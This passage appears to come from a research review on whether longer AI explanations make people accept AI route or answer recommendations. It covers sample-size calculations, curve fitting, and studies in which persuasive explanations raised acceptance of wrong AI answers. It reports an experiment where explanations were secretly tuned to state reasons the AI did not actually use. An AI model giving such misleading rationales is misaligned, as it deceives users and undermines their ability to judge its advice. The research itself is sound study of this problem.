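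A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. With enough participants, researchers could show that 1,000-character explanations persuade one more person in a hundred than 300-character ones do. Acceptance would then still be rising, but too slowly to matter for most purposes.

#### How many people the test needs

Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, an online tool for planning clinical trials, gives this formula for the number of people needed in each group:

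n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × π × (100 − π) ÷ d²

Here π is the percentage who accept and d is the margin in percentage points. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 1.282. If acceptance is 70% and the margin is 5 points,

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × 70 × 30 ÷ 25 ≈ 1,440

The study would therefore need about 1,440 people per length, or about 4,320 to compare 100, 300 and 1,000 characters. Doubling the margin from 5 to 10 points would reduce this to 360 people per length, and narrowing the margin to 2 points would raise it to about 9,000 per length. With 200 people per length, the smallest margin the study could reliably meet is about 13 points.

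This calculation assumes that the true difference is zero. If the longer text actually adds 2 points, the study needs about 2,900 people per length for the same chance of showing that the difference is under 5. But a company that only wants to know whether longer text adds 5 points or more needs only about 1,040, because it can skip the test for a drop. Showing each person several lengths can reduce these numbers further.

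Trust ratings need a similar check. Maehigashi and Yamada found no effect of length on trust in their second experiment. According to Lakens's figures, a study needs about 430 people in each of two groups to show that their average ratings differ by less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

The margin should depend on what the result is for. One extra acceptance in a hundred may be valuable to a shop with millions of customers, but it hardly justifies making every visitor read another 450 words about a walk. When researchers have no other basis for choosing a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That margin can be very wide. With 100 people per length and 70% acceptance, it would be about 19 points, and few people would call acceptance rates of 60% and 78% a plateau. Researchers also need to choose the margin before they see the data, or they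 could pick one just wide enough to include the result.

### Three curves that fit the same data

Acceptance could follow at least three curves as explanations grow longer. It could keep rising with diminishing gains, rise and then stay flat, or rise and then fall. The simplest curve with diminishing gains adds the same number of points each time the length doubles:

acceptance = a + b × log₂(length ÷ 50)

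Here a is acceptance at 50 characters and b is the gain from each doubling. The best fit to the invented data has a = 62.3 and b = 2.9. Acceptance rises by 2.9 points between 50 and 100 characters, and by the same amount between 500 and 1,000, although the second increase requires ten times as much added text. The table compares this curve with examples of the other two.

| Acceptance | 50 characters | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
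|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data | 60% | 67% | 72% | 73% |
| Diminishing gains | 62% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Rise, then flat | 60% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Rise, then fall | 60% | 68% | 74% | 71% |

Every prediction is within 4 points of the data. In a group of 200 people, chance alone would produce an error larger than 4 points about one time in five, so we can't tell from the experiment which curve is right.

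Continued gains are easiest to tell from a plateau by comparing lengths that are far apart. Between 100 and 1,000 characters, the curve with diminishing gains rises by almost 10 points, while the flat one doesn't rise. An experiment with about 350 people at each of these two lengths would have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Finding no rise would be evidence against the curve with the 10-point rise, but not against one that gains only 1 point per doubling of length.

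A study would need to test more lengths between 50 and 300 characters, such as 75, 150 and 200, to locate a threshold. With just the original four lengths, even perfect data could narrow it only to the range between two neighbouring lengths, and a gradual bend in the curve would look much like a sudden one.

#### Ceilings and unread text

Acceptance can level off because almost everyone has already accepted. If 95% of visitors accept an AI's recommendation of the river path after reading a 50-word explanation, another 450 words can raise acceptance by at most 5 points, however persuasive they are. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people chose the AI's answer to 82% of the multiple-choice questions, so there was limited room for longer explanations to increase agreement.

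Researchers can reduce the risk of a ceiling effect by having the AI recommend the less popular route, or by looking only at people who first chose the route the AI didn't recommend. If acceptance still levels off while many people remain unpersuaded, a ceiling is a less likely explanation. But some of those people may be impossible to persuade, so even a 70% acceptance rate could be a ceiling.

Acceptance can also level off because people stop reading. Suppose only one visitor in five reads past the first 50 words of a 500-word explanation, and the rest of the text raises acceptance by 15 points among those who do. Overall acceptance then rises by only 3 points. A large enough study with a 5-point equivalence margin could correctly find the 50-word and 500-word versions equivalent, even though the extra reasons substantially raised acceptance among people who read them. The company could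 safely shorten its text, but it would be wrong to conclude that more reasons don't persuade people.

Reading times can help distinguish these cases. In the news study, people spent an average of 97 seconds on the second judgment with detailed explanations and 81 seconds with brief ones. The 16-second gap would have been enough to read the extra 29 words, which would take about 7 seconds. But the times varied greatly, the difference was not significant, and the task also included writing a reason for agreeing or disagreeing. Asking about a fact that appears only in the explanation's last sentence would be a better check of whether people read that far.

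#### Evidence for a rise and fall

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that rises and then falls with length. In the study, 24 professionals judged whether GPT-5's responses to 15 questions, based on a well-known test of critical thinking, were correct. Each response contained an analysis and a conclusion, and the responses ranged from 42 to 150 words. In seven of them, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact.

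| Length of the AI's text | Recognized a wrong response (95% confidence interval) | Recognized a correct response (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13 to 42) | 72% (53 to 85) |
| Medium | 54% (36 to 71) | 81% (72 to 88) |
| Long | 31% (17 to 49) | 80% (54 to 93) |

These figures measure how well people judged the AI, not how often they accepted what it wrote. Acceptance of wrong responses followed the opposite pattern, with people accepting about 75% of short responses, 46% of medium ones and 69% of long ones. Acceptance of correct responses rose by 9 points from short to medium and then hardly changed.

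The fall in accuracy from medium to long is also uncertain. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about .07 for wrong responses. Friedman and colleagues sorted the 15 texts into three groups by word count instead of writing each one at several lengths. Only seven texts were wrong, an average of two or three per length, so the medium-length errors may have been easier to spot. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* raises a related problem with using natural differences in length. Its explanations were longer when they mentioned a benefit or other people's choices, so adjusting for length would have removed part of what the researchers wanted to study.

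The usual statistical test for a rise and fall can also find one where none exists. Researchers often fit a quadratic curve, which has the form

y = ax + bx²

plus a constant, and conclude that the relationship turns around if the squared term is significant. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, shows that this test can mistake a logarithmic curve, which never stops rising, for one that turns around. The diminishing-gains curve described above is logarithmic. A quadratic fitted to its values at 50, 100, 300 and 1,000 characters peaks at about 800 characters and then falls, whatever the gain per doubling.

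Simonsohn instead fits one straight line to the shorter lengths and another to the longer ones. The data support a rise and fall only if the first line slopes significantly up and the second significantly down. He applied the test to two published psychology results that seemed to show a reversal. In both, the initial rise was strongly significant, but the reversal was not close to significant. Data Colada, the blog where he published the test, later made the same objection to research on AI involvement and creativity.

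### The studies on one scale of words

The studies of explanation length seem to disagree partly because they compared different ranges. The table shows the texts' approximate word counts.

| Study | Lengths compared | Outcome | Where length had an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maehigashi and Yamada | 25, 50, 150 and 500 | Acceptance of a route | 150 and 500 words did better than 25 |
| Wang and colleagues | 25 and 54 | Switching between labels for news slant | 54 words led to more switching than 25 |
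| Steyvers and colleagues | 9, 24 to 34, and 64 to 115 | Confidence that the AI is right | Confidence rose at both steps |

The results of the news study and the confidence study are compatible with a plateau at about 50 words, but they don't support one, because neither study compared two lengths that were both clearly above 50 words. In both studies, every increase in length that had an effect started below 50 words. In the confidence study, the short explanations had 24–34 words and the longer ones had 64–115, so all the extra confidence could have come from the first 20 or so added words.

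The detailed explanations in the news study also varied widely in length, averaging 54 words with a standard deviation of 28, so many were probably shorter than 50 words. A new analysis could check whether people switched more often after the longest of these explanations than after the shortest. But the result would be imprecise because the detailed group had only 37 switches, and the articles with longer explanations may have differed in other ways.

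Two studies described earlier found effects when comparing texts that were all longer than 50 words. Wood and colleagues found that arguments about the environment of about 160 words changed the opinions of less knowledgeable students more than versions of 71 to 83 words did. Nizette and colleagues found that people felt more assured after a 398-word explanation of an insurance recommendation than after a 53-word one. However, the environmental arguments came from a person, and feeling assured is not the same as buying the insurance. Both results suggest that people can still respond to added text after 50 words, but neither shows that they keep accepting more AI recommendations.

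Converting Japanese characters to English words adds some uncertainty. Maehigashi and Yamada count two characters as one word. A translator who replied to Bhave's forum question *how many words do you translate?* (2009) calls the same ratio a long-standing rule of thumb. A reply to Juárez García, in *How should I count words in a Japanese text?*, divides the character count by 2.5 instead, and warns that numbers and foreign names can change the result. At that ratio, the four route explanations would be about 20, 40, 120 and 400 words long, and the proposed threshold would move to 40 words. The brief and detailed news explanations would still be on opposite sides of the threshold on average, and so would the short and long texts in the confidence study.

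The differences in what the studies measured matter more than the exact conversion. Confidence could keep rising beyond 50 words while acceptance stays level, because a visitor who has already decided to take the river path can still become surer of her choice. Switching can also rise significantly without a significant difference in final agreement, as in the news study before adjustment. An experiment that measured first choices, final choices and confidence at 50, 150 and 500 words, with enough people for an equivalence test, could show whether the studies disagree or measured different parts of the same process.

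## Whether the kind of decision changes the effect

Some of the strongest evidence that longer explanations are more convincing comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who used exam and trivia questions with correct answers. People may respond to length differently when a decision depends on preferences, values or interpretations. There are reasonable arguments that length should matter more in those decisions and that it should matter less.

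### Two opposite predictions

Length might matter more in subjective decisions because people have less to check a recommendation against. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia won't accept Sydney, however long the explanation is. But a visitor choosing a route can't look up which one is right for her, so she may judge the recommendation by its explanation, and a long explanation offers more reasons and looks more thorough.

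Length might matter less in subjective decisions because people know what they want better than an AI does. A visitor who hates crowds, for example, may ignore a page of reasons for taking a busy street. *More Isn't Always Better* notes that tasks requiring subjective judgment often produce algorithm aversion, a tendency to give an algorithm's advice little or no weight.

Both arguments can apply to the same visitor, because most subjective decisions have a factual part. She may know that she wants a quiet route but not which route is quieter, and extra text can help her mainly with finding the quieter one. Clear preferences should therefore make length irrelevant mostly for people who also know the options, such as a resident choosing between two streets he walks every week. The footbridge dilemma is an extreme case because the story supplies all the facts, and adding an argument to the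 advice made no difference there.

Algorithm aversion also doesn't show whether the kind of decision changes the effect of length, because people can accept less advice overall and still respond more to length. Suppose that lengthening an explanation from 50 to 500 words raises acceptance from 85% to 88% for trivia answers and from 50% to 60% for routes. People would follow the AI less often on routes at both lengths, but the added length would raise acceptance by 10 percentage points for routes and only 3 for trivia.

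The studies relevant to these arguments varied what the explanations emphasised, what people knew about the task or how much was at stake. None varied explanation length, so their evidence about it is indirect.

### Explanations that match a person's own criteria

*Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026) tested whether people agree with an AI more often when its explanation stresses the criteria they already use. The 167 participants first made decisions without the AI, which the researchers used to estimate how much weight each person gave to each criterion. Each participant then made 50 decisions using the two-step procedure.

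The AI's predictions stayed the same throughout. The researchers changed only the weights behind the explanation, which Yang and colleagues calculated as a mixture:

weights in the explanation = α × person's weights + (1 − α) × AI's weights

The researchers used five levels of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), with ten decisions at each, and did not tell participants about the adjustment until afterwards. Suppose an AI recommends the river path 80% for its shade and 20% for its quiet, while the visitor cares 20% about shade and 80% about quiet. At α = 0.75, the explanation would move three-quarters of the way from the AI's weights to the visitor's, giving 35% for shade and 65% for quiet. The recommendation would be the same, but the visitor would be told that the AI's main reason was quiet when it was actually shade.

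The table shows how agreement with the AI changed compared with α = 0.

| Task | What people predicted | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year | Higher at α = 0.75 and above |
| Dating | Whether someone would want another date | Higher at α = 0.75 and above, and also at 0.25 |
| Recidivism | Whether a defendant would reoffend within two years | No significant change |

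In the recidivism task, people reported more trust in the AI and more satisfaction when the explanation matched their criteria, especially when α was 0.75 or higher, but they did not agree with the AI significantly more often. Yang and colleagues think people stayed cautious because the stakes were high. That is plausible, but a non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest effect. The task also differs from the other two in familiarity, since most people have some experience of judging incomes and attraction but few have had to guess who will commit another crime.

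The researchers call the income task objective and the dating task subjective, but the dating task is not subjective in the sense used here, because participants were predicting someone else's preference. *More Isn't Always Better*, which Baba co-wrote, describes what appears to be the same task. Participants read a profile from a speed-dating event held between 2002 and 2004 and predicted whether that person wanted to see their partner again, and the dataset records the answer. All three tasks therefore had correct answers, and the study can't show how people respond when the preference is their own. The similar results for the income and dating tasks are not evidence that findings about facts carry over to such preferences.

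The study fits the idea that a longer explanation persuades because it is more likely to include a reason the reader cares about. If a visitor cares about only one of a walk's eight features, an explanation that covers two at random has a 25% chance of including it, and one that covers six has a 75% chance. An AI with information about her preferences could cover that feature in a single sentence, so personalised explanations might reach their full persuasive effect at a shorter length than generic ones.

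Munduku and Negre's experiment on leisure choices can't test this idea because it changed only the order of the sentences, so every participant still received the one that mattered to them.

### Agreeing with the reasons but not the decision

The dilemmas in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* are closer to real subjective decisions. The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas. In one, they had to choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and staying home to prepare for a work presentation.

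Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma. For someone who values friendship above achievement, the replies about the party would be as follows.

| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the decision and the reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about your friend |
| Shares only the decision | Go to the party | Turning up strengthens your reputation |
| Shares only the reasons | Stay home | A friendship lasts longer if you don't overextend yourself |

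Participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. They picked the one that shared only their reasons in 40% of cases, significantly more often than the one that shared both their reasons and their decision (31%, p = .006) or the one that shared only their decision (29%, p = .002).

These people apparently did not want an AI that only confirmed what they already thought. It is less clear whether the shared reasons attracted them, because no advisor disagreed with them about both the decision and the reasons. They may just have wanted to hear the case for the other side. When two advisors recommended the same option, sharing the person's reasons made no detectable difference (31% against 29%, p = .54). Readers may hardly have noticed the contrast, since separate annotators rated the difference between the reasons in such pairs at only 3.02 out of 5 on average.

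Every reply had between 35 and 50 words, so length can't explain the preferences. But people don't always accept advice from the adviser they choose. Someone who consults an AI to hear the opposing case might welcome a long explanation, learn from it and still do what she had planned.

The study also provides some evidence that people who know what they want rely on AI less. In a later part, participants could decline to use any advisor. The third of participants with the clearest priorities among their values refused to let an AI draft a message to a friend in 41% of cases, compared with 16% for the third with the most evenly balanced values. The refusal rates for merely consulting an AI were 17% and 5%. This analysis was exploratory and concerns whether people want an AI's help, not how they respond to its explanations.

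### People with no intuition about the task

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) examined what people do when they can't draw on their own knowledge. The researchers asked 242 people to judge from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. A simulated AI made a prediction and highlighted either age or education as the more important factor. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the names of both factors with "feature A" and "feature B", so these participants couldn't use what they knew about age and education.

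People who saw the real names agreed with the AI 54% of the time, compared with 71% for people who saw only letters. People seem to rely on an AI more when they can't judge for themselves, though the study's design may have widened the gap. The researchers deliberately made half the predictions counterintuitive, such as a low income for someone with a master's degree, which may have given people who saw the real names more reason to disagree.

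Seventy of the participants who saw the real names held the intuitions that the researchers expected. They agreed with about 87% of the predictions that matched these intuitions and about 24% of those that did not. If m is the share of predictions that match,

agreement = 0.87m + 0.24(1 − m)

This gives an agreement rate of about 55% when half the AI's predictions match people's intuitions, as in the experiment, and 71% when about three-quarters do. If more than three-quarters matched, people with intuitions would agree with the AI more often than people without them, assuming the second group's rate stayed at 71%. Preferences may work the same way. A visitor who knows she wants quiet will be less likely to accept a route down the high street and more likely to accept one along the river, so clear preferences need not reduce acceptance overall.

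The explanation still mattered to people who had intuitions. When the AI's prediction matched what they expected, they agreed in 91% of cases if the explanation highlighted education and 84% if it highlighted age (p = .017). The predictions were identical, but being in your twenties is an odd reason for a high income. The 70 people each judged two such profiles with each explanation, so the gap amounts to 10 decisions out of 140.

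Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that people with no relevant intuitions can't use an explanation to tell when a model is wrong. Extra text would not help such readers judge the recommendation, though it might still impress them. The argument covers only questions with correct answers. A liking for quiet streets can't be mistaken in the way an intuition about incomes can.

### Decisions with more at stake

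People may need more from an explanation when the decision is important. In *Does Context Affect the Rationales for Human Awareness?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2024) studied how people decide without AI. They asked 200 people which considerations they would use in six tasks, some objective, such as medical diagnosis, and others subjective, such as choosing music. Each task had a low-stakes and a high-stakes version. For instance, one task was to diagnose a cold or cancer, and another was to choose that day's dinner or the menu for a special event.

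People drew on a wider range of considerations when the stakes were high. In a second survey, about loan applications, Yang and colleagues compared an explanation showing the AI model's actual grounds with one based on the considerations people chose in the first survey. Participants rated the explanation based on people's considerations higher, especially when the stakes were high. The researchers conclude only that the explanation people need to trust an AI may depend on the situation.

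This gives some reason to expect the threshold to be at a longer explanation length for important decisions. If someone weighs two considerations for a weekday dinner and five for a wedding menu, an explanation with two reasons could cover both considerations for the dinner but only two of the five for the wedding. But the surveys recorded considerations and ratings, not whether anyone accepted a recommendation.

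High stakes can also make people rely less on AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people asked for AI advice less often and were more likely to override it when money depended on their answers to factual questions.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested advice on a subjective decision with real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would keep and how much they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. Neither AI nor human advice changed what they did. This is good evidence that people sometimes stick to their own preferences, but the AI's instructions didn't specify an amount to recommend. If the AI encouraged some people to give more and others to give less, the average donation could have stayed the same even though individuals changed their minds.

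### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would ask a subjective question and a factual one about the same options. Half the participants would answer "Which route would you rather take?" The other half would answer "Which route did most visitors take last summer?", which has a recorded answer, like the dating task. Both groups would see the same recommendation and the same explanations, at lengths of 25, 50, 150 or 500 words.

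Participants would first choose a route unaided, and the AI would then recommend the other one, so nobody would already agree with it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) offers a suitable model. Each of its ten financial scenarios had two equally good options, so the AI could recommend the alternative to someone who had already chosen well. For the route experiment, the researchers should pick routes that were about equally popular last summer. Unaided choices should also split about evenly on both questions, or one group would be harder to persuade than the other for reasons unrelated to the kind of decision.

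The result of interest is a difference between two differences:

(S₅₀₀ − S₅₀) − (F₅₀₀ − F₅₀)

Here S and F are the acceptance rates for the subjective and factual questions, and the subscripts give the number of words. A positive result would mean that length matters more in subjective decisions, and a negative one that it matters less. If about 30% of people switch to the AI's route, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points with 80% probability requires about 660 people in each of the four groups, or about 2,600 in total. Detecting a difference of 5 points requires a total of about 10,500.

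Recruiting both tourists and residents would help show why length matters, if it does. Both groups know what they like in a walk, but only residents know the streets. If longer explanations persuade tourists but not residents, people are probably using the extra text to learn about the routes.

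## Whether acceptance shows that an explanation was sufficient

An explanation can be sufficient for one purpose and not for another. Suppose a very large experiment showed that visitors take the river path the AI recommends as often after reading 50 words about it as after reading 500. Fifty words would then be enough to win acceptance, but people also read explanations to learn why the AI chose a route or whether the route is a bad choice for them, and 50 words might not be enough for that.

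| Purpose | The explanation is sufficient if | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Winning acceptance | More text would not lead more people to take the path | Acceptance rate |
| Understanding | The visitor knows why the AI recommended the path | Questions about the reasons |
| Noticing a poor fit | A visitor whom the path would not suit can tell that it wouldn't | How often people refuse recommendations that don't suit them |
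| Satisfaction | The visitor feels that the AI has told her enough | A rating |

Acceptance can be the same at two explanation lengths even when the extra text changes people's choices. Suppose an AI recommends a river path over the high street, and 70 of 100 visitors take it after reading a 50-word explanation. A 500-word version adds that the path is muddy after rain and that herons nest beside it. Ten visitors in smart shoes now switch to the high street, and ten birdwatchers switch to the river path. Acceptance is still 70%, but 20 people have made a different choice, probably a better one.

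Computer scientists also use "sufficient" in a technical sense that concerns the AI's behaviour rather than the reader's response. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests whether the features that a language model names as its reasons affect its decisions. Roughly, shade would be a sufficient reason if the AI kept recommending the river path as long as the path was shaded, whatever else changed. An explanation that cited shade would then describe the AI's behaviour accurately, but it wouldn't help a visitor who doesn't care about shade. The paper states that its method does not determine the best length for an explanation or measure whether users understand it.

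### Accepting right and wrong answers

Tasks with correct answers give the clearest evidence on whether explanations help people notice bad advice, because researchers know which advice was bad. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates very hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew some maths and science but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each person saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct.

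The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw either the model's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, arguments for the answer, or arguments for and against it. In the table, accepting an answer means judging it correct.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
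| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% |

People accepted 57.3% of answers both when they saw no explanation and when they saw arguments on both sides. However, they accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones when they saw both sides, compared with only 6 points when they saw no explanation. A researcher who recorded only the overall acceptance rate would have seen no effect from the two-sided explanation.

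The groups were small, so the improvement could be due to chance. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% interval for the 15-point difference between the two gaps runs from about −5 to +34 points.

Palod and colleagues describe the raw reasoning and the one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative", a harsher judgment than their figures support. Compared with no explanation, one-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points and of right answers by about 14. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest with no explanation (47.3%) and lower with one-sided (43.9%) and two-sided arguments (40.9%). They attribute the high figure to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That may be right, but every kind of explanation in the study still did somewhat better than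 none on this measure.

People who saw the AI's full reasoning accepted 9 percentage points more of the right answers and 3 points more of the wrong ones than people who saw a shorter summary. Length may not be the cause, because a second model wrote the summaries, so the two texts also differed in style.

An acceptance rate alone would have hidden even more in the study by Friedman and colleagues. The professionals in it caught wrong responses most often when the text was of medium length, but their acceptance of correct responses rose from short to medium texts and then levelled off. If the study had used only correct responses, it would have shown no difference between medium and long texts. If half the responses at each length had been wrong, overall acceptance would have been about 74% for short texts, 64% for medium ones and 74% for long ones, so it would have been lowest at the length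 where people judged best.

These figures are uncertain because the intervals are wide and the researchers sorted existing texts by length instead of assigning lengths. Their statistical model allowed for some questions being harder than others but apparently not for some people being more sceptical, so the true intervals could be even wider. They also could not separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of the time people spent reading it.

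Participants' comments about their judgments suggest that something other than length influenced those judgments. The planted errors were all in the conclusion, and many people noticed that it did not follow from the earlier steps. One wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Friedman and colleagues recommend displaying the reasoning and the conclusion separately to make mismatches easier to spot. A short text laid out this way might help people more than a long one that mixes the two.

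### Persuasive explanations of predictions

If explanations make people accept more advice, both good and bad, whether people benefit depends on how good the advice is. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters also read a prose explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The three styles had similar average word counts.

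People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = .03). They seemed to rely on it less when the explanation was extremely persuasive, and they took longest to decide in that condition. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often they were right (p = .44).

More reliance should have improved accuracy, because GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. If an explanation raises acceptance by 10 points for right and wrong predictions alike, people gain seven correct decisions out of 100 and lose three, so their accuracy rises by 4 points. For accuracy to stay the same, acceptance must rise more for wrong predictions than for right ones. An exploratory analysis gave some support for this, as reliance on wrong predictions increased as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. Participants also found out after every decision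 whether they had been right, which gave them more opportunity than most chatbot users have to learn when to doubt the AI.

Lukassen and colleagues obtained a more dramatic result, but their judges were language models, not people. In one test, the researchers distorted the data behind some forecasts of household electricity use, making consumption look too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The models judged whether each forecast was reliable. They identified 30% of the distorted forecasts as unreliable when they saw only the data, and 15% when they also read an AI-written explanation. For ordinary forecasts, the explanation raised the share they correctly called reliable from 95% to 98%.

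The explanations described the distorted data accurately but did not point out that a household should not use so little electricity in winter. A human reader might notice the problem, or might be reassured by fluent prose, as the models seemed to be. The researchers suspect that people would do worse than the models, but they have not tested this.

Explanations can also improve trust and performance together. In *Experimental Investigation of Explanation Presentation for Visual Tasks with XAI*, a 2024 study by Maehigashi, Yamada and Fukuchi, people searched for and identified things in images with an AI's help. Showing only the AI's result improved both trust and performance on simple tasks, while adding an easily interpreted heatmap of the areas the AI had focused on improved both on complex tasks. How much explanation is enough to do a task well may therefore depend on how hard the task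 is, and a threshold found for one route choice need not apply to another.

### Rejecting promising ideas

The best evidence from a partly subjective decision comes from an experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 72 experts and 156 community volunteers decide which of 48 real health proposals should go on to the next round. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some also read its rationale.

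Screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale for criteria that called for personal judgment, but the rationale made no significant difference for criteria that anyone could check against facts. Experts and volunteers responded alike. The difference between the two kinds of criteria supports the idea that people rely on an explanation more when they have less to check it against, although the study compared a rationale with none and did not compare rationales of different lengths.

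Greater compliance did not lead to better decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later account of the same experiment by Lane and colleagues, reports that screeners made better decisions with the AI than without it, but that adding rationales to the recommendations did not improve their decisions further. Lane and colleagues also found signs that rationales led screeners to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

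*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), the newest version of the research, is more definite about this harm. It reports that the rationales made screeners especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including mistaken ones. Screeners overrode the AI less often when overriding it would have been right. The paper attributes this to screeners accepting persuasive text instead of checking the proposals themselves.

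A "mistaken" rejection here means one that went against a panel of experts. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the panel had four members. Four experts can share a taste for certain kinds of project, and another four might have picked different proposals. The result shows that rationales moved screeners toward the AI's recommendations and, for some proposals, away from the panel's, but it is weaker evidence that those proposals deserved to go through.

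The screeners' mouse movements suggest that some of them still checked the AI's recommendations. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it, particularly if they had a rationale to read. Some apparently used the rationale to find fault with the recommendation. But screeners who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to look for support for their view, so the pattern doesn't show that closer reading made them sceptical.

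### Feeling informed and being informed

People can be satisfied with an explanation that does not contain the information they think it does. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants answered yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the raw reasoning. But a different model had written the arguments afterwards to defend the AI's answers, so they were not a record of how the AI reached those answers.

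People did not always judge answers more accurately when they found the explanation helpful. When they called the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The ratings may not have caused this difference, since someone who spots a mistake will probably call the text unhelpful. With the written arguments, people judged more accurately when they called the text helpful, at 60% versus 50% for one-sided arguments and 64% versus 51% for two-sided ones. But a company that chose its explanations by asking these participants which ones helped would have picked the one-sided arguments, and people accepted more wrong answers with those than with any other kind.

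Understanding can also improve without any rise in acceptance. In Munduku and Negre's experiment on leisure choices, people understood explanations much better when the sentences came in an order that suited them, but they were no more willing to accept the recommendation. Measuring only acceptance would have missed this improvement.

Acceptance, understanding, satisfaction and the ability to notice bad advice can change independently. Maehigashi and Yamada measured acceptance and trust. Even if later studies confirm where the plateau they found begins, that would not show whether people who read 1,000 characters knew more about the routes than people who read 100, or were better at telling which route suited them.

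### Testing fit when no answer is right

When a decision has no right answer, researchers can still test whether an explanation was effective by comparing the recommendation with what the person said she wanted. *Explaining recommendations* (Tintarev, 2009) describes effective explanations as ones that help people find things they will like even after trying them, and discard things they would not. Tintarev contrasts this with persuasion, which succeeds whenever someone takes the item.

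In the route experiment, each visitor would first say what matters most to her in a walk. The AI would then randomly recommend either a route that fits her answer or one that clashes with it. If explanations help people judge fit, acceptance should be high for recommendations that fit and low for those that clash. The invented results below assume that half the recommendations fit.

| Explanation | Accepted when it fits | Accepted when it clashes | Gap | Accepted overall |
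|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 60% |
| 50 words | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 72.5% |
| 500 words | 95% | 50% | 45 points | 72.5% |

When explanations lengthen from 25 to 50 words, overall acceptance rises from 60% to 72.5%, but the share of decisions that match people's stated preferences (accepting a route that fits them or refusing one that clashes) falls from 70% to 62.5%. Most of the increase in acceptance comes from routes that clash with those preferences, so the gap in acceptance between fitting and clashing routes narrows from 40 to 25 percentage points.

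Overall acceptance doesn't change between 50 and 500 words, so a study that measured only overall acceptance would report a plateau beginning at 50 words. But the gap grows from 25 to 45 points, and people act on their stated preferences in 72.5% of decisions. In this example, 50 words are enough to win acceptance, but people are worse at noticing a poor fit at that length than at the other two.

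A narrower gap doesn't always mean that people end up worse off, because most of an AI's recommendations may fit. If p is the share that do, then

decisions in line with preferences = p × acceptance of fits + (1 − p) × (100% − acceptance of clashes)

When 90% of recommendations fit, this gives 78% for the 25-word explanation and 80.5% for the 50-word one, so the more persuasive text does better. The two do equally well when 80% fit. Getting more people to accept may be useful if the AI predicts its users' preferences well, but the more persuasive text would do more harm than good if its recommendations were guesses.

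The percentage-point gap in acceptance between recommendations that fit and those that clash can also shrink simply because acceptance of those that fit is already near its ceiling. Researchers can check for this by comparing odds. The odds of acceptance are six times as high for recommendations that fit as for those that clash when explanations are 25 words long, and about 3.8 times as high when they are 50 words long, so the ceiling does not fully explain the smaller gap.

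The study would need nearly 1,100 visitors to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point change in the gap, with about 270 in each of four groups (two explanation lengths, each with fitting and clashing recommendations).

#### What counts as a clash

A visitor may have good reason to accept a route that clashes with her stated preference. She may have said that speed matters most, then learned that the river path takes only five minutes longer and decided that the shade is worth the extra time. People often don't know what they want until they see what is available, and a good explanation can help them find out. The test would count this visitor as poorly informed even though the explanation did what it should.

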